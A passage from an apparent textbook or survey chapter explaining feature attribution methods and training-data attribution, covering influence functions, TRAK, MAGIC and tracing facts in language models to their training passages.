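| LRP, positive contributions only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | ½ | 2½ | 3 |

All of these results are calculated correctly. The methods disagree about h because the horse makes no difference while the tag is present but would make a difference of 1 if the tag were absent, and each definition treats that backup role differently.

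### What it means for a feature to be absent

Integrated gradients and Shapley values depend on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is a photograph of a clearly visible horse without a tag, so h = 3 and t = 0. The detector gives this picture a 3, the same as the picture being explained, so the scores must add up to zero. Integrated gradients give −1.2 to h and 1.2 to t, and Shapley values give −1 and 1. The barely visible horse, which had a score of 0 or ½ before, now counts against the prediction.

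Both sets of scores are right, but they explain different things. With the zero baseline, the scores explain why the picture scored 3 and not 0. With the other baseline, they explain why a picture with such a poor view of a horse scored as high as one with a good view. Readers can't tell which of these a heat map explains unless they know its baseline.

No pixel value in a photograph clearly means "absent." Integrated gradients often uses black, but then black pixels always get a score of zero, even when they are part of a black horse. SHAP typically averages over training examples, which avoids choosing a single arbitrary color but mixes parts of different pictures.

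Covering a region with a gray patch has a related problem, because the patch can also add information. A classifier may have learned to use features such as the patch's straight edges or smooth surface. Lapuschkin and colleagues found an example in the deep network that did not rely on the horse tag. The network took only square images, so the team filled the margins by repeating the pixels at the border. In airplane pictures, this mostly produced plain blue margins, which the network learned to use as evidence of an airplane. Changing the padding method strongly changed its output. For this network, covering part of a picture with a smooth blue patch might well raise the airplane score, whatever was underneath.

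Researchers therefore try to use less conspicuous replacements. Bach and colleagues checked their heat maps for the Fisher vector model by replacing patch descriptions with random ones drawn from the patterns the model had fitted to its training images. Replacing the highest-scoring regions first made the model's output fall faster than replacing regions in random order, so the heat maps contained information about the model. Others paste in a blurred copy of the region, but a blurred patch is also unusual. No replacement is neutral for every model.

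### Random weights and random labels

The output of an edge detector, a simple filter that doesn't use the classifier, can look as convincing as a heat map that highlights the object. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for telling them apart.

The weight test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down to the input, and recomputed the heat map at each stage. A map that reflects what the network learned should change. The label test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its heat maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

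Plain gradients and GradCAM, which computes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network and produces especially crisp pictures. It failed because its maps stayed almost the same when all the weights were random.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how the team compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible even with many layers randomized. When the team ignored the signs of the scores, the maps before and after randomization were still similar, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input, so the product still shows the picture even if the gradients are random. This also affects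 LRP, since its basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases.

Two groups objected to the tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images partly caused the results. If a picture contains a single handwritten digit on a black background, any reasonable map will highlight the digit, whether the network is trained or random. They therefore built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, each image contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and the trained network's map highlighted the espresso.

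Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a team that included developers of LRP, raised the other objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They proved that a map of random noise gets a nearly perfect result on the weight test, because two noise maps have nothing in common. The test therefore favors noisy methods. They also pointed out that randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change above them can make the lake affect the output, and a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomization. When they instead covered the highest-scoring regions with blurred patches and measured the fall in the network's output, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient and integrated gradients.

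These objections show that the weight test is a poor way to rank methods, and that calling guided backpropagation independent of the model was an overstatement. But neither group disputes that a useful map must depend on the model. If a map of an ordinary photograph with one central object looks the same for a random network, it gives little reason to think that the trained network uses what the map highlights. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* reaches a similar conclusion about methods that do well on other measures but fail these tests.

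### Watermarks that carry no information

The horse case had no control group, so it is unclear whether the heat map would have highlighted the tag even if the model had not learned to associate it with horses. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this question with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the dataset. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark, so it was a useful clue. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version.

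The networks trained with the informative watermark learned to rely on it. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, they scored 92 on new images with the same pattern of watermarks but 79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored 89 on both.

The heat maps barely distinguished the two groups. Clark and colleagues measured the importance each method assigned to the watermarked area relative to the whole image. This ratio was about 2 for all three groups of networks when the test picture had a watermark, and about 1 when it didn't. The watermark's presence in the test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained 2% to 3%. The highest ratios came from the networks that had never seen a watermark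 in training.

Clark and colleagues also reversed the coding of brightness, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. This doesn't change the picture or the information available to a network, and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. But integrated gradients, a version of SHAP and one version of LRP now mostly gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. The toy formulas suggest that this happens because gradient times input gives a white pixel a score of zero if white is coded as 0. Integrated gradients do the same if the baseline is 0, which the reversal changes from black to white.

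The results call for caution because the team took absolute values of all scores, which removed their signs. In the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, the signs separated trained from random networks. A signed map might have shown that the watermark counted toward "dog" in one group of networks and toward neither animal in the other. The study also used only one type of network, with the methods at their default settings.

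A highlighted feature may also be uninformative by itself when the map is accurate. Suppose that x₁ is the quantity to predict plus some noise, and x₂ is the noise alone. The best model is x₁ − x₂. Every reasonable method will give x₂ a score because the model uses it, but x₂ alone carries no information about the answer. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. A network may use a watermark in this way, to work out what the fur underneath looks like, and training it to ignore the watermark would then make it worse.

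None of this casts doubt on the main finding about the horse classifier, since Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from pictures and saw the prediction change. It does weaken the heat map as evidence on its own, though the map is still useful for deciding what to test. The deep network's map did not highlight the tag, but the team used different versions of LRP for the two models, so the difference between the maps could come from the method rather than the models.

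### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two properties many people consider desirable are an obstacle to solving this problem with better methods. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

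Consider a loan model that depends only on income x, in units of $10,000, and an applicant with x = 5. The baseline is x = 0. With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at f(5) − f(0). Here are three possible models:

| Model | Below x = 4 | From x = 4 up | f(5) | f(0) | Score of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | x − 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | x/2 | 6 − x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 4 − x | x − 4 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

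Earning slightly more would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, but income has the same score in both. Models A and C are identical for everyone who earns more than $40,000, yet their income scores have opposite signs. The score depends on what the model does at an income of zero, which is irrelevant to this applicant.

The general proof uses the same idea. For any behavior of the model near the applicant and any score, one can adjust the model between the applicant and the baseline so that it has both. Linearity extends this to models with many inputs, because a model may ignore all features but one. Therefore, no rule for guessing the local behavior from the score can guarantee better results than a coin flip.

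The theorem has two main assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighborhood the user cares about, which is nearly always the case. The class of possible models must also be flexible enough to contain the bent ones, which is true of ReLU networks of reasonable size. The theorem does not cover linear models, where all these methods work.

This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce models like B or C. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested how well attributions predicted whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature, for changes of up to a tenth of the feature's range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing nearly everywhere. Changing the baseline affected the results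 for integrated gradients, but there was no way to know in advance which baseline would be better. Plain gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on the tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing. However, people usually read a heat map by regions, and the image tests scored single pixels, so they were harder than finding a tag in a corner.

Even under the theorem, the gradient by definition gives the right answer for sufficiently small changes. For larger ones, a user can change the feature many times and watch the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs of a model are enough to tell with over 90% reliability whether it is sensitive to a watermark of ten pixels, provided that its output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs needed for a guarantee covering every possible combination grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Testing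 one specific edit, such as removing the tag, takes two runs.

Retraining a model can also change how its features rank. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no full ranking of them can be both faithful to each trained model and stable from one model to the next. Something similar happened in the regression, where removing one sample reversed the order of the two features. The paper proposes combining the scores of many models. The combined scores describe which features models trained this way tend to use, which helps more with studying a dataset than with explaining one particular model's decision.

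### Why a tag meant "horse"

The heat map and the edited pictures showed that the tag affected the prediction, but not why the model associated a line of text with horses rather than boats. These methods all hold the parameters fixed, and the explanation lies in how training produced those parameters. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the benchmark's creators had collected its images automatically from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and that the horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. The tag was therefore a good predictor of horses within this collection.

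According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, the deep network did not rely on the tag partly because it had already learned from ImageNet to recognize many more animals, including zebras and sorrel horses, by their appearance. The Fisher vector model was trained only on the small PASCAL VOC dataset.

The researchers found the cause by looking through the photographs, after using the heat map to see which corner to check. Scoring each training image, or regions within the images, could in principle identify the tagged photographs directly. Leave-one-out effects might miss them, since removing one tagged horse photograph leaves others with the same tag.

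## Tracing a dog-or-fish classifier's prediction to its training images

The team that studied the horse classifier found the tagged photographs by looking through the training set. Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) showed how to calculate, without retraining the model, which training images a prediction depends on.

Koh and Liang took 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish from ImageNet and trained two classifiers to tell them apart. One was a support vector machine (SVM) with a kernel that compares pictures pixel by pixel and gives the most weight to close matches. The other used Inception v3, a deep network already trained to recognize objects. They froze all of its layers except the last. The frozen layers turned each picture into a list of features, and only the last layer learned to separate dogs from fish.

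Both classifiers correctly labeled the same picture of a fish. For each classifier, Koh and Liang estimated how the loss on that picture would change if they removed any one training image. A training image is helpful if removing it would raise the loss, and harmful if removing it would lower the loss.

For the SVM, training images whose pixels differed greatly from the test picture had almost no influence. Among the closer ones, fish mostly helped the prediction and dogs mostly hurt it. For the Inception classifier, pixel distance mattered much less, and both fish and dogs could help or hurt. Some of its most helpful training images were dogs. Koh and Liang concluded from the two most helpful images for each classifier that the Inception classifier had learned the distinctive look of clownfish, while the SVM had only matched pictures superficially.

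### Deriving the influence function

Let R(θ) be the average loss over the n training samples, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimize it. Changing the weight of one sample z by a small amount ε changes the training objective to R(θ) + εL(z, θ). Setting ε = −1/n cancels the sample's term in the average, which is the same as removing the sample.

Write θ̂(ε) for the new minimum. The slope at a minimum is zero:

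∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

This holds for every ε, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is zero too. At ε = 0 that derivative gives

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the response of the parameters gives

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

By the chain rule, the loss on a test input changes at the rate −∇L(z_test, θ̂) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). Multiplying by ε = −1/n gives the estimated change in test loss when z is removed:

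(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

The training gradient on the right is large for samples that the model fits badly, so outliers and mislabeled images tend to have a lot of influence. The inverse Hessian accounts for how the other samples limit the parameter change. In a direction where the loss curves steeply, moving the parameters would make many other predictions worse, so one sample can't move them far. The test gradient then converts the parameter change into a change in test loss. If we replace the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of the prediction, the formula gives −1/3 for sample C in the three-sample regression, the same first-order estimate we found earlier. TracIn uses a similar product without the inverse Hessian and sums it over checkpoints.

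Leaving out the inverse Hessian (H⁻¹) can give a training image's estimated influence the wrong sign. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without H⁻¹ every training 7 appears to help with a test 7 and every 1 appears to hurt. With H⁻¹, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image.

The same term explains how a training image of a dog can help the Inception classifier recognize a fish. With all other layers frozen, this classifier is a logistic regression on the frozen features. Training on a dog lowers the fish score along that dog's features, so it raises the fish score of a test image whose features, after the correction by H⁻¹, point the opposite way. A person comparing the two images won't see a resemblance that explains the dog's influence, because it comes from the difference between their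 features.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For ResNet-50, a common image network with 25.5 million parameters, it would have about 650 trillion entries. Koh and Liang therefore never compute it in full. They solve the equation Hs = ∇L(z_test) for the vector s with methods that only need products of H with a vector, each of which takes about as long to compute as a gradient. They need to solve it only once per test picture, because the score of each training image is the dot product of s with that image's gradient, divided by n.

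### Checking the scores by retraining

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with actual retraining on models of handwritten digits, not on the two dog-or-fish classifiers. For a logistic regression with 55,000 training images, they removed each of the 500 most influential images in turn and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. They retrained this network by continuing for 30,000 steps from its existing parameters rather than starting from scratch.

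Koh and Liang did retrain the Inception classifier's last layer in a different test. They used a version of the influence formula for changing a training image, rather than removing it, to find tiny changes, invisible to a person, that would do the most damage to a prediction. The classifier had labeled 591 of 600 test pictures correctly. Altering one of the 1,800 training images, chosen separately for each test picture, flipped 335 of those 591 predictions, and altering ten flipped all but one. A single training image could therefore decide many of this classifier's predictions, though Koh and Liang expected such attacks to be harder with more training data.

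In another of their experiments, training samples led to the source of an error more directly than parameters did. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to predict which of about 20,000 diabetic patients would return to the hospital. The data included 24 children, three of whom had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving three readmissions among four children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was hard to see from the weights, even though each belonged to a named feature, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang picked a misclassified child and scored the training samples by their influence on that prediction, the four children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient.

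### Where deep networks break the assumptions

The derivation treats θ̂(ε) as a function, so there must be exactly one minimum for each ε. A strictly convex (bowl-shaped) loss guarantees this. Deep networks have many minima with similar losses, and retraining can end in a different one.

The derivation also requires the loss to have positive curvature in every direction, which makes its Hessian H invertible. A network's loss is often flat in some directions, and it can curve downward if training has not finished. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the diagonal of H. This makes the matrix invertible but also limits how far the parameters can move.

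The first line of the derivation also assumes that training has converged, so that the slope is zero, but most training runs stop before that point. When Koh and Liang trained their small network for another 500,000 steps, its training loss still fell from 0.14 to 0.12.

The loss also has to be smooth enough to have second derivatives. An SVM's loss has a kink, and the formula greatly overestimated the effects of removing training images for an SVM trained on digits. Smoothing the kink in the calculation raised the correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining to 0.95.

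The Inception classifier avoided most of these problems because Koh and Liang trained only its last layer, which made the optimization convex. But the images used to train the frozen layers get no score, even though they shaped the features that every prediction depends on.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested the formula on networks trained in full. For the 40 most influential training images in a set of handwritten digits, it compared the estimates with the measured effects of training further without each image. For the test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 parameters but 0.24 for ResNet-50. The correlation also depended on the test image. For LeNet, which has 44,000 parameters, it was 0.83 for the highest-loss image and 0.28 for one with a median loss.

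Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the loss more bowl-shaped and often helped. In a tiny network trained on measurements of iris flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without. But some of the networks trained on CIFAR-10 did better without it.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for both test images they tried. The low correlations were partly due to the retraining results. When they trained the original model a little longer on all the images, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing a single image.

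### An accurate answer to another question

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the mismatch between influence functions and retraining into five parts. Two are errors, one from the straight-line approximation and one from solving the equation with the Hessian inexactly. The other three arise because the formula describes a model that starts from its trained parameters (a warm start), is held near them by damping, and doesn't train any further on the remaining data, instead of one retrained from scratch.

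To test this reading, they defined a target that includes all three features, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the trained parameters. The PBRF is the θ that minimizes

(1/n) Σ D(f(xᵢ; θ), f(xᵢ; θˢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term penalizes changes in the model's outputs on the training set, where D measures the distance between two outputs. The second rewards a higher loss on the removed sample z. The third, which comes from damping, keeps the parameters close to their previous values.

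Bae and colleagues removed randomly chosen samples from a set of handwritten digits and correlated the influence estimates with three versions of the truth:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from a warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

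The correlations with the PBRF are impressive, but each is based on a small number of removals, and the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52. Across a set of tasks that included training a small language model, the three differences in the question accounted for most of the mismatch, and the two errors accounted for little of it.

This contradicts part of the earlier diagnosis by Basu and colleagues, who had found that warm starts and fresh starts gave similar results and had blamed depth. Bae and colleagues found a large gap between the two kinds of start and no strong relationship with depth.

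The PBRF is a reasonable target for some purposes. Bae and colleagues found it useful for finding mislabeled images, where the question is which samples the finished model has difficulty fitting. It is much less suited to questions about a hypothetical training run, such as what a model would have learned without a certain photographer's pictures, because the network in that run would have started from random parameters and might have developed different features.

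### Noise from the seed

Retraining from scratch has its own difficulty, because the resulting model varies with the random seed. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, asked how often the effect of one sample stands out from this noise. They treated the trained model as a random draw from all the models that the same data could produce, so a sample's leave-one-out effect is also random, with an average and a spread.

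They used training sets of 150 handwritten digits and 500 CIFAR-10 images, small enough to remove every sample in turn. For each version of the data they collected 50 models, the last five checkpoints from each of ten runs. They then calculated a p-value for each pair of a training and a test image, which is the probability of an average effect of that size if the training image had no effect. Researchers usually look for values below 0.05. With a small convolutional network and different starting parameters in each run, the average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for CIFAR-10.

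When Nguyen and colleagues fixed the starting parameters and changed only the order of the samples, the average fell to 0.025 for the digits but stayed at 0.49 for CIFAR-10. Larger models were noisier. For a vision transformer in which they trained only a small add-on, the average was 0.79 on the digits, even with fixed starting parameters.

These figures probably understate the noise, because the test compares each of the 50 models with each of the 50 trained without the sample and wrongly treats the 2,500 differences as independent.

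Nguyen and colleagues also found that the average scores from influence functions and several simpler gradient methods did not correlate with the average effects of retraining. One method, which compares only the directions of two gradients, gave much more stable scores than retraining did. The researchers took this as a sign of overconfidence, since an estimate should not be more stable than what it estimates. They advise trusting attribution only for pairs with a consistent effect across seeds. Such pairs were rare but appeared in most of their experiments, and finding them takes many training runs.

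Suppose that removing one training image raises the average loss on a test picture by 0.001, while the loss typically varies by 0.1 from seed to seed. Measuring the effect to within half its size would take about 80,000 independent training runs with the image and another 80,000 without it.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore describe leave-one-out effects as noisy rather than broken. They argue that an attribution method should predict how the distribution of trained models changes, not the result of a single retraining run. They report that common methods approximate the distribution well after one sample is removed. But removing one sample hardly changes the distribution, so a method that predicted no change would also come close.

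Their stronger result is a derivation of influence functions that doesn't require a single minimum. It follows the response r, the rate at which the current parameters change as sample z is gradually removed, through every training step. At each step, the curvature of the loss shrinks the existing response. If z is in the batch, its gradient adds to the response. Late in training the two balance on average, which happens when

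Hr = (1/n) ∇L(z, θ).

Solving for r gives H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)/n, the same parameter change as in Koh and Liang's formula. Here H is the Hessian at the minimum this run reached, which can differ between seeds. The proof still requires that the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way, that the run settles in a local minimum, and that the sample's gradient does not point in a direction where the overall loss is flat. On a small regression task, the correlation between the influence estimates and the responses tracked through training reached about 0.9 late in training.

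This gives influence functions a use that the original derivation did not suggest. Training several models with different seeds and shifting each by its own influence estimate gives an approximate sample of the models that would result without z. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used this method on handwritten digits to choose training images whose removal would make the outputs vary less between runs, and retraining confirmed the predicted change.

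### Predicting the results of many training sets

Removing many samples at once changes the output more than removing one, so the effect is easier to distinguish from the noise. This is the idea behind the linear datamodeling score, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed. For one test input, the procedure is:

1. Draw m random subsets of the training set, each containing the same fraction of the samples.
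2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for the test input.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the samples in that subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual outputs.

Averaging over many test inputs gives the method's overall score. Between 100 and 500 trained models are usually enough, according to Park and colleagues. A rank correlation only measures whether the subsets are in the right order, so the predicted values can be far too large or small. Random subsets test a method's scores as a whole, so a method could do well overall and still rank the wrong image as most influential.

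Datamodels, a method from earlier work by some of the same researchers, optimizes for this test directly. It trains on a large number of random subsets S₁, …, S_m and fits one coefficient per training sample by minimizing

(1/m) Σⱼ (β · 1ⱼ − f(Sⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ |βᵢ|.

Here f(Sⱼ) is the output of the model trained on subset j, and 1ⱼ is a list with a 1 for each sample in the subset and a 0 for each sample left out. The last term pushes the coefficients of unimportant samples to zero. The fitted coefficients predict outputs for new subsets well, and because they come from actual training runs, the method doesn't assume convexity or convergence. But an accurate fit can require training tens or hundreds of thousands of models.

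TRAK is designed to reach similar accuracy with only a handful of models. It replaces the trained network with a linear approximation whose input features are the slopes of the network's output along each parameter. For a yes-or-no classifier, this turns the problem into a logistic regression, and statisticians have a good formula for the effect of leaving one sample out of such a regression. The formula divides by one minus a leverage term, like the exact correction in the three-sample regression. A network has too many slopes to store for every sample, so TRAK uses random projections to compress them into much shorter lists. On CIFAR-10 and a language task, Park and colleagues used TRAK to match the accuracy of datamodels while using 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

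All of these methods add up the scores of single samples. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) points out that this overcounts near-duplicates, since two copies of the same photograph don't provide twice the information. The paper instead scores a whole group by how much more uncertain the prediction becomes without it. A second copy then adds little to the group's score, so the selected samples are more varied. Because the score measures uncertainty, it doesn't show whether the group pushed the prediction toward "dog" or "fish."

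### Differentiating through a training run

The estimates so far start from a finished model or average over many models. MAGIC instead takes the derivative of a whole training run. Training is a long chain of simple calculations, so the chain rule applies to it as it does to the layers of a network. Ilyas and Engstrom used MAGIC to predict almost perfectly the effect of dropping 1% of CIFAR-10.

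The method goes through the training run backward. It first calculates how the test loss depends on the final parameters. Then, for each step from last to first, it calculates how much every sample in the batch affected the test loss through that step, and how the test loss depends on the parameters before the step. A sample's score is the sum of its contributions over all steps. With an optimizer such as Adam, the calculation also includes the optimizer's running averages. The method does not depend on reaching a minimum, so it works even if the loss is not convex or training does not converge.

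MAGIC was also accurate on a language model. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, which has about two billion parameters, with random 1% subsets of the fine-tuning data left out. MAGIC's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.97 with the true losses, while TRAK and another leading method did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, unlike those of the other two methods.

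As on CIFAR-10, the retrained models used the same seed as the original. This puts TRAK at a disadvantage, because it is designed to predict an average over seeds. Estimating the data's typical effect with MAGIC would require averaging its scores over many runs.

The training run must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data. If doubling a tiny change in one sample's weight produces far from double the effect, a derivative is useless for prediction. Many standard training procedures don't meet this requirement. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it was often enough to train for a few hundred steps first and start the analysis from there, but this leaves out the effect of the data used in those first steps. Even in a smooth run, the derivative describes only small changes, and its predictions became less accurate as they dropped more of the data, up to 20% of it.

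MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each test input, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 image, this took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, much less than TRAK needed. But TRAK's computation barely grows with the number of test inputs. Scoring all 600 test pictures in the dog-or-fish experiment with MAGIC would take as much computation as 1,800 to 3,000 training runs. Removing each of the 1,800 training images in turn and retraining would take 1,801 runs, so MAGIC would have no real computational advantage.

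Other methods follow the training run with approximations that need less compute. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the errors in these approximations. They compared the estimates with the effect of leaving one sample out of a single training step and then continuing the run as before. Earlier methods estimate this effect with the formula for plain stochastic gradient descent, even though most current models are trained with AdamW.

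Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW. For the language model GPT-2, it raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried. For a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, it raised the correlation from 0.12 to 0.51 at a middle learning rate.

Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation at each step. Larger learning rates make each step's error bigger, and the errors build up more when more training steps remain. On a small network for handwritten digits, even the AdamW version had a correlation of only 0.21 at a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 0.79 at 0.00001. The study did not test MAGIC, and its figures can't be compared directly with MAGIC's because leaving one sample out of one step is a much smaller change than dropping 1% of a dataset.

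The estimates were most reliable near the end of training, when few steps remained for errors to build up. Deng and colleagues used this to choose training data during a run, scoring each candidate by its estimated effect a few steps later instead of at the end. In their four experiments, this worked at least as well as scoring samples over a complete run and then retraining on the best ones.

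## Tracing grammar and facts in a language model to training sentences

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its training samples are passages of text, and the correct label at each position is the token that comes next. The model's loss on a sentence is low if it gives the sentence a high probability. To attribute the sentence, researchers usually estimate how much each training passage lowered that loss. They can rarely check these estimates by retraining, because training a large language model even once is expensive.

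Grosse, Bae and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which covered four models with at least 810 million parameters each. They found that the passages ranked as most influential had a more abstract connection to the text being explained in larger models, and depended more on shared wording in smaller ones. They checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which describes a small adjustment to the trained model rather than a new training run. The check therefore showed that the calculation was accurate, but not that the model had learned anything from the top-ranked passages.

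### Making the Hessian small enough

Even for a model with 356 million parameters, which is small by current standards, the Hessian in the influence formula has about 127 quadrillion entries. Grosse and colleagues used a refined version of K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which shrinks the matrix in three steps.

K-FAC first replaces the Hessian with an average of products of gradients, calculated for next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. The resulting matrix never has negative curvature, so a little damping makes it invertible. But the matrix leaves out the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the network's outputs.

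K-FAC then drops every entry that links weights in different layers, which leaves one block per weight matrix. A matrix with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 4.2 million weights, so its block still has 17.6 trillion entries.

The last step uses the form of the gradient. At one position in the text, the gradient for the weight from input i to output j is aᵢsⱼ, where aᵢ is the signal arriving at input i and sⱼ is the slope of the loss along output j. Each entry of the block is an average of aᵢsⱼaₖsₗ for two weights. K-FAC treats the signals and the slopes as statistically independent, so that the average splits in two:

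E[aᵢsⱼaₖsₗ] ≈ E[aᵢaₖ] · E[sⱼsₗ].

The averages on the right fit into two tables, one of 1,024 by 1,024 and one of 4,096 by 4,096. Together they hold about 18 million numbers, a millionth as many as the full block, and inverting the two tables gives the inverse of the block. But K-FAC ignores any connection between the signals and the slopes, for example if a layer's strongest signals occur mainly where the model assigns high probability to its predicted next token. The refined version, EK-FAC, measures the curvature again along the main directions K-FAC finds, which takes another pass over the data.

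### Compressed gradients and TrackStar

Even with a tractable Hessian, the training gradients are too large to store, because each passage has a gradient as large as the model and there are millions of passages. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compressed the gradients with random projections like TRAK's, which roughly preserve dot products. This let them search all 365 million passages of web text (160 billion tokens) used to train a model with eight billion parameters.

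Their method, TrackStar, treats the gradients of training passages and test sentences in the same way:

1. Divide each entry of the gradient by its typical size, which the optimizer has already estimated during training.
2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers.
3. Correct for entries that tend to vary together, using a matrix that stands in for the Hessian.
4. Scale the result to length one.

The score is the dot product of the two results. The matrix in step 3 comes partly from the test sentences, which reduces the weight of anything they all share, such as the wording of a question template.

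Compressing the gradients loses detail. Even compressed, they took up 87 terabytes, and the scores for the largest model were still improving with longer lists when Chang and colleagues reached their memory limit. The matrix in step 3 uses the tokens that actually came next, not the model's own predictions, so it approximates the curvature only loosely. Step 4 discards the size of the gradient, which keeps long, irrelevant passages from ranking high for almost everything. But the score then no longer estimates how much the loss would change, so it can rank passages but cannot show that the top one matters much.

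### Passages that state a fact and passages that make it likelier

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, with prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". They compared it with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Although BM25 doesn't use the language model, its top ten results included a passage stating the fact for 85% of the facts, compared with 52% for TrackStar.

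TrackStar did better than BM25, however, when the team measured the effect on the model. They gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. TrackStar's top ten passages raised it by 2.11 percentage points on average, and BM25's by 0.83. In a similar test on Wikipedia sentences, those that TrackStar selected had more effect than even sentences known to state the fact.

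This test favors methods like TrackStar because the effect of one small training step depends mostly on the dot product of the two gradients, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. The test also measures what a passage would add to the finished model, not what the model learned from it earlier. If the model learned a fact early in training, passages stating it may have small gradients by the end.

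When prompted to complete a sentence with the city where the runner Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. The top-ranked training passage was about a political scientist in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name. In that case, no passage taught it the fact, and a search for one would fail.

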